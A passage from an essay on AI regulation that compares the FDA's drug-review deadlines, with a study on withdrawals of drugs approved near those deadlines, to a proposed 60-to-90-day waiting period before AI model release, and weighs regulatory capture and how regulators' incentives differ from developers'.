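Regulators work under pressure too. In 1992 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration deadlines for reviewing new drugs, because slow approvals were keeping treatments from patients. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals then bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 27.8, and the agency's staff disputed the data. Still, the study is some evidence that deadlines affect regulators much as they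 affect companies.

The companies may also shape the rules. Barez worried about firms "capturing regulation for their benefit", and the developers now asking for laws can best afford to comply with them. Officials may also be too cautious because they fear blame, as hospital boards probably are.

An outside body still helps if its pressures differ from the company's. Investors do not push a regulator to meet launch dates, and a regulator can be blamed for an accident at any company it oversees, while a developer is not held responsible for a rival's. How much the pressures differ in practice depends on the details of the law. Under Amodei's plan, the waiting period would run for 60 to 90 days unless the responsible agency extended it. An agency with too few staff to finish its review in that time would have to either let the model through without a complete review or routinely extend the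 wait, which would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones.
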